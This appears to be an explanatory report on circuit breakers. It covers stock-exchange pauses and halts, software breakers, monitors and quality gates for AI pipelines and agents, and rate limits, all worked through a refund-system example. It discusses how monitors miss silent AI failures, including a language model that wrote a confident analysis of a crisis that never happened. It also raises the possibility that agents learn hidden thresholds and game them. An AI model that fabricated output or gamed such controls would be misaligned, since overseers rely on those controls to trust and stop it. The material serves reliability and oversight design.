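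Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided comparing different periods by using the way the Tokyo Stock Exchange sets its limits, which are fixed in yen for each range of share prices. If the limit is 30 yen, for example, a 1,000-yen share has to move 3% to cause a pause, but a 1,400-yen share has to move only 2.1%. This difference has little to do with how the company is doing or what happened overnight, so it makes some stocks more likely than others to pause after a similar move, nearly at random. Economists call this kind of variation an instrument.

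The study covers the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange from January 2014 to March 2021, or about 873,000 daily observations. About 9% of these began with a pause at the morning opening. Kasahara and Yamada estimate that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31% and narrowed the bid-ask spread by about 0.08 percentage points. Without the instrument, pauses appeared to make stocks more volatile. Prices at the eventual opening were about as accurate with a pause as without one, so the delay did no detectable harm to price discovery.

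The benefit of a pause was larger for stocks that traded less often. It was smaller in the conditions that most worry regulators: when a stock had fallen overnight or in the previous few days, when it had been very volatile the day before, and on days when the whole market moved sharply.

Kasahara and Yamada's Tokyo study has the better method for isolating the effect of a pause, but the two studies measured different things. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had pauses with one that did not, so their estimate includes any change in how traders behave because a pause might happen. Kasahara and Yamada compared stocks that did and didn't pause in a market where everyone already knew the rule, so their results leave out any nervousness the rule causes across all stocks. A pause could calm trading in one stock even if the rule makes traders more nervous overall.

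Tokyo pauses typically followed a move of 1.5% to 3% before the day's trading began, when nobody could rush to trade ahead of the pause. They ended as soon as new orders brought the price back within range, and half lasted no more than three minutes. The Nasdaq pauses interrupted trading already in progress, followed much larger moves and lasted a fixed five minutes. Kasahara and Yamada add that the Nasdaq sample was concentrated in small, less liquid companies, but Hautsch and Horvath report that their selection slightly favoured large ones, so company size is probably not the main explanation.

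The Nasdaq conditions more closely resemble a software fault in the middle of the day. The Tokyo result is more reliable but applies mainly to modest shocks, and Kasahara and Yamada say that larger shocks and pauses during continuous trading still need study. The exchange's owner supplied their data and published the paper in its own series, though both researchers work at universities.

There is also some evidence on whether pausing a stock keeps its problems from spreading, which is the purpose of a decoupling measure. Hautsch and Horvath found that a paused stock moved less closely with its industry and the wider market after trading resumed. *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014), which examined trading suspensions in July and August 2011, suggests that a halt may do little for the halted stock but limits the spread of poor trading conditions to other stocks when the market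 is falling. Separating a stock from the market also has a drawback, because many investors trade groups of stocks together. Moise (2023) studied the US pauses during the COVID-19 crisis and concluded that they interfered with trading and fragmented the market.

### Halting the whole market

US stock markets halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes. If the fall reaches 13%, trading stops for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Newsquawk's *US Equity Market Circuit Breakers* listed these three levels in April 2025.

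The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the several corrections that led to these levels. The exchanges introduced the halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. They set the first threshold at 250 points, which was then a 12% fall. As share prices rose over the next decade, 250 points became a smaller and smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points in early 1997, but when the Dow fell that many points in October, the drop was only 4.54%. SEC staff later noted that the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that the market had needed a halt.

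In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. That was too high to halt trading in the crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. The exchanges then lowered the threshold to 7% under a pilot rule. The refund system could go wrong in the same way as the 1988 rule. If the retailer set its cut-off at a fixed number of dollars and its business grew, ordinary payouts would eventually stop the system.

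The 7% threshold first took effect in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, and stopped the market four times in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

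A central processor checked the index every second and sent an alert when the index crossed the threshold. The exchanges then halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds and about 900,000 series of options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. Some options trades arrived too late to be stopped by the halt, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 of them over the four days.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors trade futures on the same index, did not receive the automatic alert. Its staff listened to a conference call with the other exchanges and stopped trading by hand, so trading stopped about a minute after each threshold was crossed, even though the automatic part of the system checked for a fall every second. Roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts were traded in the meantime, and the exchange let those trades stand.

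The halt of 16 March came one second after the opening, before most of the stocks in the index had begun trading. The Working Group considered preventing halts in the first minutes of the day but decided against it. All the stocks in the index reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

The reopening procedure made some difference. Two exchanges required reopening auctions to finish within a set price range and extended an auction if the orders did not yet match within it. Funds that reopened under these rules were less likely to hit another single-stock pause within the next five or 30 minutes than funds on Nasdaq, which had no such restriction at the time but has since adopted one.

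The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its report is inconsistent about how calm the market became. In the main analysis, stock volatility settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring, but in the conclusion it settled near the level of January, before the turmoil. The Working Group also did not compare the results with what would have happened without the halts. Volatility often subsides after an extreme spike, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the halts.

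*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group and found a more mixed result. Prices became more volatile and spreads widened immediately after the market reopened, but the halts also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The study interprets this as stabilising.

### The magnet effect

Investors who expect a halt may sell early and so help to trigger it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how this could happen even among calm, well-informed investors. In its model, one of two groups is more optimistic about the stock and borrows money to buy more shares. During a halt, these investors could not sell if bad news arrived and might be unable to repay their loans, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money by the time trading stops.

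At that point only the pessimists are willing to buy more, so the price has to fall to what they think the stock is worth. Investors anticipate this and start selling earlier. As the price approaches the threshold, volatility rises, and the price becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the rule. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the rule existed would underestimate how often trading will halt.

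The model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) starts with a market that works perfectly, so there is no panic for a halt to stop. The model is therefore useful for identifying the harm halts can do, but not for deciding whether they are worthwhile. The published version finds that a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or because of irrational speculation.

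The researchers also tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article by Vereckey from MIT's business school, reports that they measured the market's distance from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, further sharp falls became more likely, and the rise in volatility accelerated. These results fit the model, but volatility also tends to rise during a steep fall when no halt is near, so the pattern alone does not confirm it.

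The exchanges disagree. The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and that after each of the four halts the index stopped falling before it reached 13%. This is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would only make a halt more likely, and five days are too few to measure a change in likelihood. The Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached.

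The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, has somewhat better evidence, summarised in its press release *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers examined individual trades and price quotes from March 2020 and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Investment Executive reported that the same study also found wider spreads after the halts. Exchanges designed and operate the halts, so they have an interest in finding them effective. The Working Group's advisers came from large investment and trading firms, which also use these markets.

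Part of the disagreement may come from studying different kinds of halt. The 2017 model assumes that the market stays closed for the rest of the trading period, which is much more like the 20% rule than a 15-minute break. Investors have less reason to fear a short break. China's experience in January 2016 supports this distinction. A fall of 5% in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed it was down 7%. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, ending the session after 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

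Something similar happened in the US market in October 1997. When the market reopened after the first halt, it fell to the next threshold within 24 minutes and closed for the day. SEC staff thought the low thresholds should be raised. According to the Working Group's history, the small gap between the thresholds, along with the threat of early closure, may have added to the selling.

| Halts | First threshold | Next threshold | Effect of the next threshold | Did the market reach it? |
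|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | about 7.2% | Closed for the day | Yes, 24 minutes after reopening |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | Closed for the day | Yes, 7 minutes after reopening |
| US, March 2020 (four halts) | 7% | 13% | 15-minute halt | No |

The danger seems greatest when a short halt leaves the market close to triggering a much longer one. The table covers only a handful of cases, and the markets differed in many other ways, so it suggests a design rule but does not prove one. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, note that nearly three decades of research had not resolved the wider dispute over circuit breakers.

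Hui Chen, who led the work on the model, recommends wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile. He would also prefer regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying only on the price. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. A halt does harm in such cases by delaying the price's response to real news. Winkelmann (2025) found that after an interruption, S&P 500 futures settled at prices that consistently overshot the efficient ones.

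### How a pause can correct a price

The mechanism is clearest in Tokyo, because Kasahara and Yamada could see each order placed during a pause. On 13 March 2020, for example, Toyota shares were due to open at 5,850 yen, down from 6,309 the day before. That price was below the permitted range, so the exchange delayed the opening and widened the range every three minutes. New buy orders arrived in the meantime, and the shares opened nine minutes late at 5,926 yen.

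Across all the morning pauses, about 14% of the initial price move had reversed by the time trading began. Most of the pressure to reverse came from traders who placed new orders against the move, at better prices than the market's current estimate, which pushed the estimate back. Traders who cancelled orders that had gone along with the move contributed less.

Hautsch and Horvath saw similar behaviour on Nasdaq. During pauses, traders placed more sell orders after a sharp rise and more buy orders after a sharp fall. More than half of the orders placed during a pause were still there when trading resumed, so most were probably serious offers rather than attempts to test the market. Prices also began to settle soon after the pause started, so the researchers concluded that having a pause matters more than its exact length.

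A pause therefore works best when outsiders with money disagree with the current price and are willing to trade. This may explain why the benefits shrink when the whole market is falling. In Tokyo, traders were less willing to bet against a fall than against a rise. The World Federation of Exchanges found that the firms that supply buy and sell orders were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock. Since October 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange has reopened its index futures five minutes before the stock market reopens from a 15-minute halt, so that traders have a new price to refer to.

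Unlike a stock market, the refund system has no outside traders to correct its decisions during a pause. If the fraud-scoring service fails and the retailer pauses the software for five minutes, 3,000 claims will join the queue. The software will approve all of them when it restarts unless someone has repaired the service or sent the claims elsewhere.

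## Automatic cut-offs inside AI pipelines

Commercial AI systems are usually pipelines, in which one program fetches data, a model makes a decision and other programs carry it out. Software circuit breakers are a standard way to contain a fault at one stage of the pipeline.

### The three-state breaker

Michael Nygard popularised the software circuit breaker in his book on keeping large systems running, most recently *Release It!, 2nd Edition* (Nygard, 2018). It deals with a program that calls another over a network and gets no answer. If many callers are left waiting, they run out of memory or connections and fail too. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, gives a short working version, which places the breaker between the two programs and keeps it in one of three states:

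1. Closed is the normal state. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that traffic flows. The breaker passes on every call and counts failures. In Fowler's example a successful call resets the count to zero, and the breaker opens when the count reaches five.
2. While the breaker is open, callers immediately get an error and the broken program receives no calls, which may help it recover if it was overloaded.
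3. After a set time the breaker becomes half-open and lets one call through as a trial. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the timer starts again.

The version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a fixed period instead. Fowler also suggests tripping on a failure rate, such as 50%, or setting different limits for different errors. The calling program needs a fallback for when the breaker is open, such as queuing a card payment or showing slightly outdated data.

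This works well if the retailer's fraud-scoring service stops responding. The refund software handles ten claims a second, so five failures take about half a second, plus the time a call takes to time out. The breaker then opens and claims go into a queue.

### Faults that count as successes

In the fault described earlier, however, the fraud-scoring service promptly returns a zero for every request. An ordinary breaker would count 600 successes a minute and stay closed. The software normally refuses 30% of claims, so approving them all would cost the retailer about $7,200 a minute.

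*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that connects applications to AI models, classifies such failures as silent because they pass every health check. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs of this kind, which intermittently degraded the answers of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers and some answers contained odd characters or broken code. The company admitted that it had taken too long to notice. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's notice about one period of degraded quality that lasted 56.5 hours.

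A language model can also hide an error by turning it into plausible text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on language models. In one, a bug saved an error page in place of news, and the model sent the user a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. Every automated test passed. People reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu studied a single system and included only incidents with a silent phase, so the figures help explain how such faults are found but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

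A breaker for AI therefore has to watch the content of outputs or their effects. The half-open state also needs to change, because a single trial claim will come out right 95% of the time even if the courier fault is still present, and that will close the breaker. The retailer would need to test a batch of old claims with known correct answers.

### The study of 150 incidents

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its health checks. Such silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a company's document search converted its files into numbers with a new model but still used the old one for users' questions. The average similarity between questions and the documents retrieved fell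 from 0.78 to 0.41, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days.

Paul and Nandy then built a pipeline of six components, including a document search, a language model and a program that operates external tools. They introduced 23 faults, one for each type in their catalogue, and ran each 100 times with and without each safeguard. Their circuit breaker opened after 5 failures in 30 seconds. It reduced the mean cascade depth (the number of components a fault reached) from 3.8 to 0.4.

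Quality gates check the material passing from one component of an AI pipeline to the next. One gate required the retrieved documents to have an average similarity above 0.62, which would have caught a nine-day failure. Another compared the model's answer with those documents. In tests, the gates caught 73% of silent degradations before they reached users.

Of the 150 incident reports, 97 came from public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and a small number of organisations supplied the other 53 anonymously. Each incident had a documented cause and had either affected users visibly or alerted an engineer on call. The sample therefore excludes undiscovered faults, and the true delay for silent failures is probably longer than 4.2 days. At least one diagnosis is also doubtful. Paul and Nandy attribute a failure to a number that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001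 between two programs, but ordinary 64-bit arithmetic stores both as the same value.

The fault injection shows that breakers and gates can work, but the percentages may not hold in live systems. Paul and Nandy chose the faults, built the safeguards and calibrated them on a single test system, and describe the results as indicative. They argue that a breaker should track quality as well as error codes, but do not report how much each contributed to the drop in cascade depth. They also give no rate of false trips. The 73% means little unless readers know how many good answers the gates blocked, because a gate that blocked every answer would catch 100% of the bad ones.

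### Checks with known false alarms

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. The simplest checks did best. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the data the agent had received, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call.

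| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A second language model as judge | 55% | 5% |
| Statistical monitor of the agent's behaviour | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating the total and checking tool calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The judge worked on a different set of runs, so its figures are only roughly comparable. Dubey wrote the simple checks after inspecting failures in the same runs, then tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. The two checks together caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs.

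A program could recalculate the answers to these tasks, but the retailer cannot calculate whether a parcel arrived. Dubey found that monitors cannot detect a plausible wrong value without an outside reference, and the courier fault produces such values. The retailer can at least check that an order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price paid, and that the customer has not already received it. It could also stop the software after 50 identical fraud scores in a row. That rule would catch the stream of zeros in five seconds, with a loss of about $600.

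Even low false-alarm rates matter at this volume. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions would delay about 30 good claims a minute. Finding no false alarms in 127 healthy runs is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 2%, which would delay about 12 claims a minute.

A warning also has to trigger a response that stops the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. A fault was detected in a third of the runs, but detection never led to a response that removed the faulty state. This is a good reason to put the cut-off in a separate program that works without the agent's cooperation.

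### What could stand in for a share price

An exchange can halt trading based on the share price. The refund system has no single number like that, but the retailer could monitor payouts per minute, the approval rate, or how far the software's decisions differ from their usual pattern.

Payouts are the closest measure of the actual loss, and the retailer knows them immediately. But a busy day with 43% more claims would raise payouts as much as the failure of the fraud-scoring service would, even if the software were working properly.

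Measuring the approval rate removes the effect of volume. A cut-off set at 80% over the last minute would catch the total failure after about 20 seconds, at a loss of $2,400, and random variation would trip it less than once a year. It would never catch the courier fault, which raises the rate only to 74%. A second cut-off, at 73% over the last ten minutes, would catch that fault after about seven and a half minutes, at a loss of $7,200. However, a product recall that brought in 100 extra valid claims a minute would trip this cut-off falsely, because it would also raise the rate to 74%.

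The third measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, used earlier for known outcomes, now applied to the decisions themselves. If the retailer records only "approved" or "refused", the courier fault supplies just 0.0039 units of evidence per claim, and the measure is no better than the approval rate. Recording the reason for each refund helps. Suppose the software normally approves 5% of claims as lost parcels, and the courier fault raises this to 9%. Then

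D = 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.05) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.65) + 0.26 × ln(0.26/0.30) = 0.0157

The three terms cover refunds for lost parcels, refunds for other reasons, and refusals. With four times as much evidence per claim and the threshold of 22.3 from the earlier example, a CUSUM monitor would detect the fault in about 2.4 minutes instead of 9.5. But D shows only that the decisions have changed, and they would change in the same way if the courier really began losing more parcels.

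| Signal | Normal | Courier fault | Everything approved | Harmless event that looks like a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts a minute | $16,800 | $17,760 | $24,000 | 43% more claims |
| Approval rate | 70% | 74% | 100% | A product recall |
| Distance D from usual decisions | 0 | 0.016 | at least 0.36 | A real rise in lost parcels |

The retailer would do better to watch several signals than to look for a perfect one. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites Pandey's study of seven types of failure in AI agents, in which no standard measure detected more than two of the seven. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive checks while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

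All three signals also come from the software that may be at fault, whereas a share price combines the judgements of many people with money at stake. The retailer's nearest equivalents are audits, which are slow, and customer complaints. Customers complain when the software wrongly refuses a refund, but few will complain about receiving money they were not owed.

### A proposal for markets of AI agents

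Prices might matter again if AI agents traded with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper from Google DeepMind by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, considers a future in which large numbers of agents buy and sell services, and proposes circuit breakers for these markets. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a surge in the number of new tools agents create.

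The response would be tiered. A local problem might lead to higher transaction costs or rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market. A serious one could trigger a pause in all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically trigger analysis of the anomaly, and full activity could resume once someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds for their proposal and report no experiment testing it. Their triggers have the same weakness as the retailer's payouts, since transactions and new tools may multiply just because the agents are doing useful work. A fault could also keep spreading through the essential activity they exempt, much as computer worms spread through the few unfiltered routes in the quarantine simulations.

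The closest test so far is a simulation. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, asked three language models how they would trade in various situations, then had hundreds of simulated agents trade a single stock by following the answers. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The market also had "value traders", who bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value of $100.

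In an experiment by Wang and Saxena, a single fake headline about an investigation made 400 agents sell almost together, and the price fell by about 9.6%. The fall was only 1.1% when they added a simple rule outside the models that froze the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price fell unusually fast within 60 seconds. The exchanges' Limit Up-Limit Down rule did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the headline, because the sales were spread over four minutes and lowered the five-minute average price that the rule uses as its reference.

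In a separate crash started by an outside seller, 400 agents following one model deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. The fall reached 35.9% when the agents made decisions faster, once every minute, but combining the freeze with hard loss limits kept it to 9.2%. Wang and Saxena concluded that the fast part of the system should be a fixed rule that does not wait for a model. None of the 15 published trading-agent designs they reviewed described such a rule.

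The experiment supports automatic cut-offs for groups of similar agents, but it tested only one local freeze in a market with a known true price. It did not test the tiers, the other triggers or the decision to resume.

### Pauses without outside traders

In Tokyo, traders corrected the price during a pause by placing new orders. Value traders played a similar role in Wang and Saxena's simulation because the rule froze only the agents, but the refund system has no such traders.

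Pausing a model that gives wrong answers will not improve it, but the pause gives staff time to find the cause, and late evidence such as audit results or corrected courier records may arrive. A pause may also let an overloaded service recover by stopping new requests, which was the original purpose of the software breaker.

In Dubey's repair experiment, the system returned each failed run to an earlier step and tried again. Repeating the work rescued 16% of the failures, but telling the agent which check it had failed rescued 45%. When a tool was broken, trying again usually gave the same bad result. A timed pause suits overload, but these results suggest that a wrong decision needs new information or a repair before work resumes.

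### Can a magnet effect arise without traders?

The magnet effect depends on someone expecting the halt and having a reason to act before it. The refund software does not predict halts, but the retailer's customers might. If fraudsters learned that the retailer halted all refunds once payouts reached a daily limit, they would submit their claims early and trigger the halt sooner.

Similar feedback can arise without any expectation. Suppose the retailer's app automatically resubmits any claim that has waited ten seconds. As the system slows down, submissions rise and may trip a breaker that counts them. Wang and Saxena's simulation produced a more severe version with a stop-loss rule that sold an agent's shares once it had lost 3%. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. A limit that only stopped the agent from trading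 did not cause this collapse. Where possible, cut-offs should therefore withhold an action rather than trigger one, because an automatic response can spread the fault.

AI agents that learn from experience could produce the effect in its original form. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, agents might hurry to finish their business before transaction costs rose. The proposal would keep monitoring details hidden from the agents to prevent gaming, but agents that reached the threshold often enough might work out where it was. Wang and Saxena's experiment did not test this possibility because its agents followed fixed probabilities.

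### What the cut-offs cost

The rate of false trips varies widely between models, even under the same rule. In a calm hour of Wang and Saxena's simulation, the freeze stopped agents based on one model 0.6 times on average, and agents based on another 2.4 times. Each freeze lasted ten minutes, so the second group spent about 24 minutes of the hour unable to place orders. A less sensitive threshold reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

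Customers also get worse service each time the breaker trips. Paul and Nandy's breaker stayed open for 30 seconds, which would affect 300 refund claims. Holding those claims in a queue does little harm. If the retailer instead approves every claim below $20, customers get a quick answer, but the fallback introduces its own wrong payments, and anyone who learns the rule can exploit it.

Simple checks add little delay. The breaker added less than 2 milliseconds to a request, and the quality gates added about 120 milliseconds. A language model that judges every step is much more expensive and, according to Dubey, can cost more than the agent it supervises.

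Upkeep may be the larger expense. Dubey applied a behavioural monitor calibrated on one model to another model doing the same task. The monitor could barely distinguish good runs from bad and flagged 75% of healthy ones, but it worked well again after recalibration. A retailer that changes its refund model may therefore need to collect a new set of normal decisions before it can trust such a monitor.

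Monitors can also fail silently. In the assistant that Wu studied, 67 checks had done nothing for months because they were running empty commands, and another fault disabled a monitoring script for a week. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to confirm that each safeguard responds. The retailer could do the same by regularly sending a run of zero fraud scores through a test copy of its refund system.

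## Rate limits and imposed delays

A rate limit works even if every monitor has missed the fault, but it holds back good actions along with bad ones.

### The token bucket

The usual way to build a rate limit is the token bucket. For the refund system it works as follows:

1. A counter, the "bucket", starts with b tokens and can never hold more than that.
2. The limiter adds r tokens a minute until the bucket is full. (Here r is the refill rate, not the rate of damage.)
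3. Each refund uses one token.
4. If the bucket is empty, the refund waits for the next token. Some systems refuse it instead.

At most b + rT refunds can pass in any period of length T, because the bucket holds at most b tokens when the period begins, at most rT more arrive during it, and each refund uses one.

A simpler limiter that counts refunds and resets the count every minute gives a weaker guarantee. With a limit of 450, it could allow 450 refunds in the last second of one minute and another 450 in the first second of the next. A token bucket with r = 450 and b = 500 would allow at most 515 in those two seconds.

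Suppose the fraud-scoring service fails and the software approves every refund request for 30 minutes. Without a rate limit, it pays 18,000 refunds, or $720,000. A limit of 350 a minute with a burst allowance of 500 would cap the total at 500 + 350 × 30 = 11,000 refunds, or $440,000.

The healthy system pays 420 refunds a minute. A limit of 350 would delay honest customers' refunds every day, and after 24 hours about 100,000 refunds would be waiting. The retailer therefore has to set the limit above its normal volume. At 450 a minute with the same burst allowance, the fault can cause at most 14,000 refunds, or $560,000.

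Probably 70% of the $160,000 in refunds held back are valid, so the limit prevents only about $48,000 of the $216,000 in wrong payments. It helps so little because this fault raises the volume by only 43%. If a bug sent every refund a hundred times, the same limit would block about 99% of the payments.

The courier fault does not trigger the limit of 450 refunds a minute, because it only raises refunds from 420 to 444 a minute.

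### Choosing what to limit

A bucket can also count dollars, or apply to one customer or one type of refund. Suppose a program confuses cents with dollars and makes every refund a hundred times too large. The number of refunds stays normal, so only the dollar limit takes effect.

| Limit | Paid in 30 minutes if everything is approved | Paid in 30 minutes during the courier fault | Paid in 30 minutes if amounts are 100 times too large |
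|---|---|---|---|
| None | $720,000 | $532,800 | $50.4 million |
| 450 refunds a minute, burst of 500 | $560,000 | $532,800 | $50.4 million |
| $18,000 a minute, burst of $20,000 | $560,000 | $532,800 | $560,000 |

A cap of, say, $200 on each automatic refund would stop most of the oversized payments before any money was sent. It would not affect the other two faults, where the average refund is still $40.

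A limit per customer stops one person from claiming fifty times, but it doesn't cap the total number of claims across all customers. It also works only if the retailer can tell customers apart, since a fraudster with several accounts gets a separate allowance for each.

Handling the courier fault requires a separate limit on refunds for lost parcels. These normally run at 30 a minute, and the fault raises them to 54. With a limit of 36 a minute and a burst allowance of 60, the bucket would be empty after about three minutes, and 18 refunds a minute would then join a queue. Wrong payments would fall by only a third, because the limiter doesn't distinguish parcels that were really lost from those that weren't. But the retailer would see from the growing queue that something had changed, much sooner than from ten audits an hour.

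### The virus throttle

A rate limit can slow a self-reinforcing fault from exponential to steady growth. In the earlier example, bad refunds doubled every hour and reached 10,000 in ten hours. If the customers claiming them all gave the same rarely used reason, and the retailer limited refunds for that reason to 60 an hour, the total would take about a week to reach 10,000.

Williamson, of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory, applied this idea to computer worms in *Throttling Viruses* (2002). An infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while a healthy one contacts new machines less often and keeps returning to the same few. He therefore limited only connections to new machines.

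Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version that ran on each computer:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. Connections to these go through immediately.
2. If the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a queue.
3. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same machine, and updates the list.
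4. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connections.

A worm that tries v new machines a second adds about v − 1 connections to the queue each second, so the throttle should stop it after roughly 100/(v − 1) seconds. The table compares this estimate with the times Twycross and Williamson measured and with those in a 2003 Virus Bulletin article they wrote with two colleagues.

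| New machines tried per second | Estimated stopping time | Measured stopping time | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 seconds | 106 seconds | 104 |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 26.5 seconds | 25 |
| 20 | 5.3 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| 100 | 1.0 second | 0.9 seconds | 1 |
| 850 (Slammer) | 0.12 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

The measured time for Slammer is too short for a queue of 100 to fill at the stated rate, possibly because the worm sent its first messages in a burst. The throttle still stopped it well within the 8.5 seconds the worm needed to double. The throttle also let fewer connections out from faster worms, whereas a slow human response allows the most damage when the worm is fast. A worm that tried only one new machine a second would never fill the queue, and the researchers left such slow threats to ordinary antivirus software.

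They also released a real worm, Nimda, on an isolated network of 16 machines. Without throttles it infected all of them in about 20 minutes, and with a throttle on every machine it did not spread. Throttling half the machines did not slow the infection, but Twycross and Williamson found that it cut the worm's traffic by more than half. With 12 machines throttled, the *Virus Bulletin* article says the worm took about an hour to reach every machine, but Twycross and Williamson say it had still not done so after 70 minutes. Partial coverage was also a weakness of the simulated internet quarantine.

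Throttling had little effect on normal users. The *Virus Bulletin* article reports a trial in which three people used throttled computers for two months. About 98% of their connections went through without delay, and the longest delay, five seconds, occurred once in more than 80,000 connections. The users did not notice the throttling. However, three people are too few to represent a large company, and the researchers acknowledged that some healthy machines look infected, such as web crawlers, which have to contact many new machines quickly.

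A worm could also switch off a throttle on the machine it had infected. The researchers suggested moving the throttle elsewhere in the network, such as to the server that sends outgoing email. The retailer could similarly ask the payment company to enforce its refund limits. A bug in the refund software could not then disable the limits, and they would also cover the forgotten overnight job.

### Retry storms

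Programs often retry a request that is refused or gets no answer. This works well for a brief glitch, but if a service is overloaded, every retry adds to the load. Engineers call the result a retry storm.

If each request fails with probability f and the program retries up to three times, the average number of attempts is

1 + f + f² + f³

Normally few requests fail, so retries add almost no load. If the fraud-scoring service stops answering altogether, every request is retried three times and the service receives 2,400 requests a minute instead of 600. Retries multiply when several programs call one another in a chain. If three layers each retry three times, one claim can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests at the last service. The extra requests can keep the service overloaded after engineers have fixed the original fault.

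Programs that retry failed requests commonly use exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. However, requests that fail at the same time are then retried at the same time. If 600 claims build up during a one-minute outage and are all retried together, the service receives 600 requests in a second instead of its usual ten. If each retry is instead delayed by a random time within the next minute, the retries add only about ten requests a second.

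Backoff delays retries but doesn't reduce their number. If the outage continues and each new claim still retries three times, the load eventually reaches 2,400 requests a minute. A retry budget prevents this by limiting retries to a fraction of ordinary requests. The retailer can implement one with a token bucket, adding a tenth of a token for each new claim and removing one token for each retry. Once the burst allowance is used up, the load stays at or below 660 requests a minute. With a budget at each of three layers, the maximum load multiplier falls from 64 to 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33.

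If a payment company sends a refund but its confirmation gets lost, a retry could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the refund software should give each refund a unique reference number, so that the payment company can recognise the repeat and ignore it.

### Spending limits for AI agents

An AI agent can also repeat failed steps, and each step may cost money. Suppose a faulty agent calls a paid service once a second at two cents a call. A limit of 60 calls a minute would let it continue indefinitely, at a cost of $1,728 a day. A $50 limit on its total spending would stop it after about 42 minutes.

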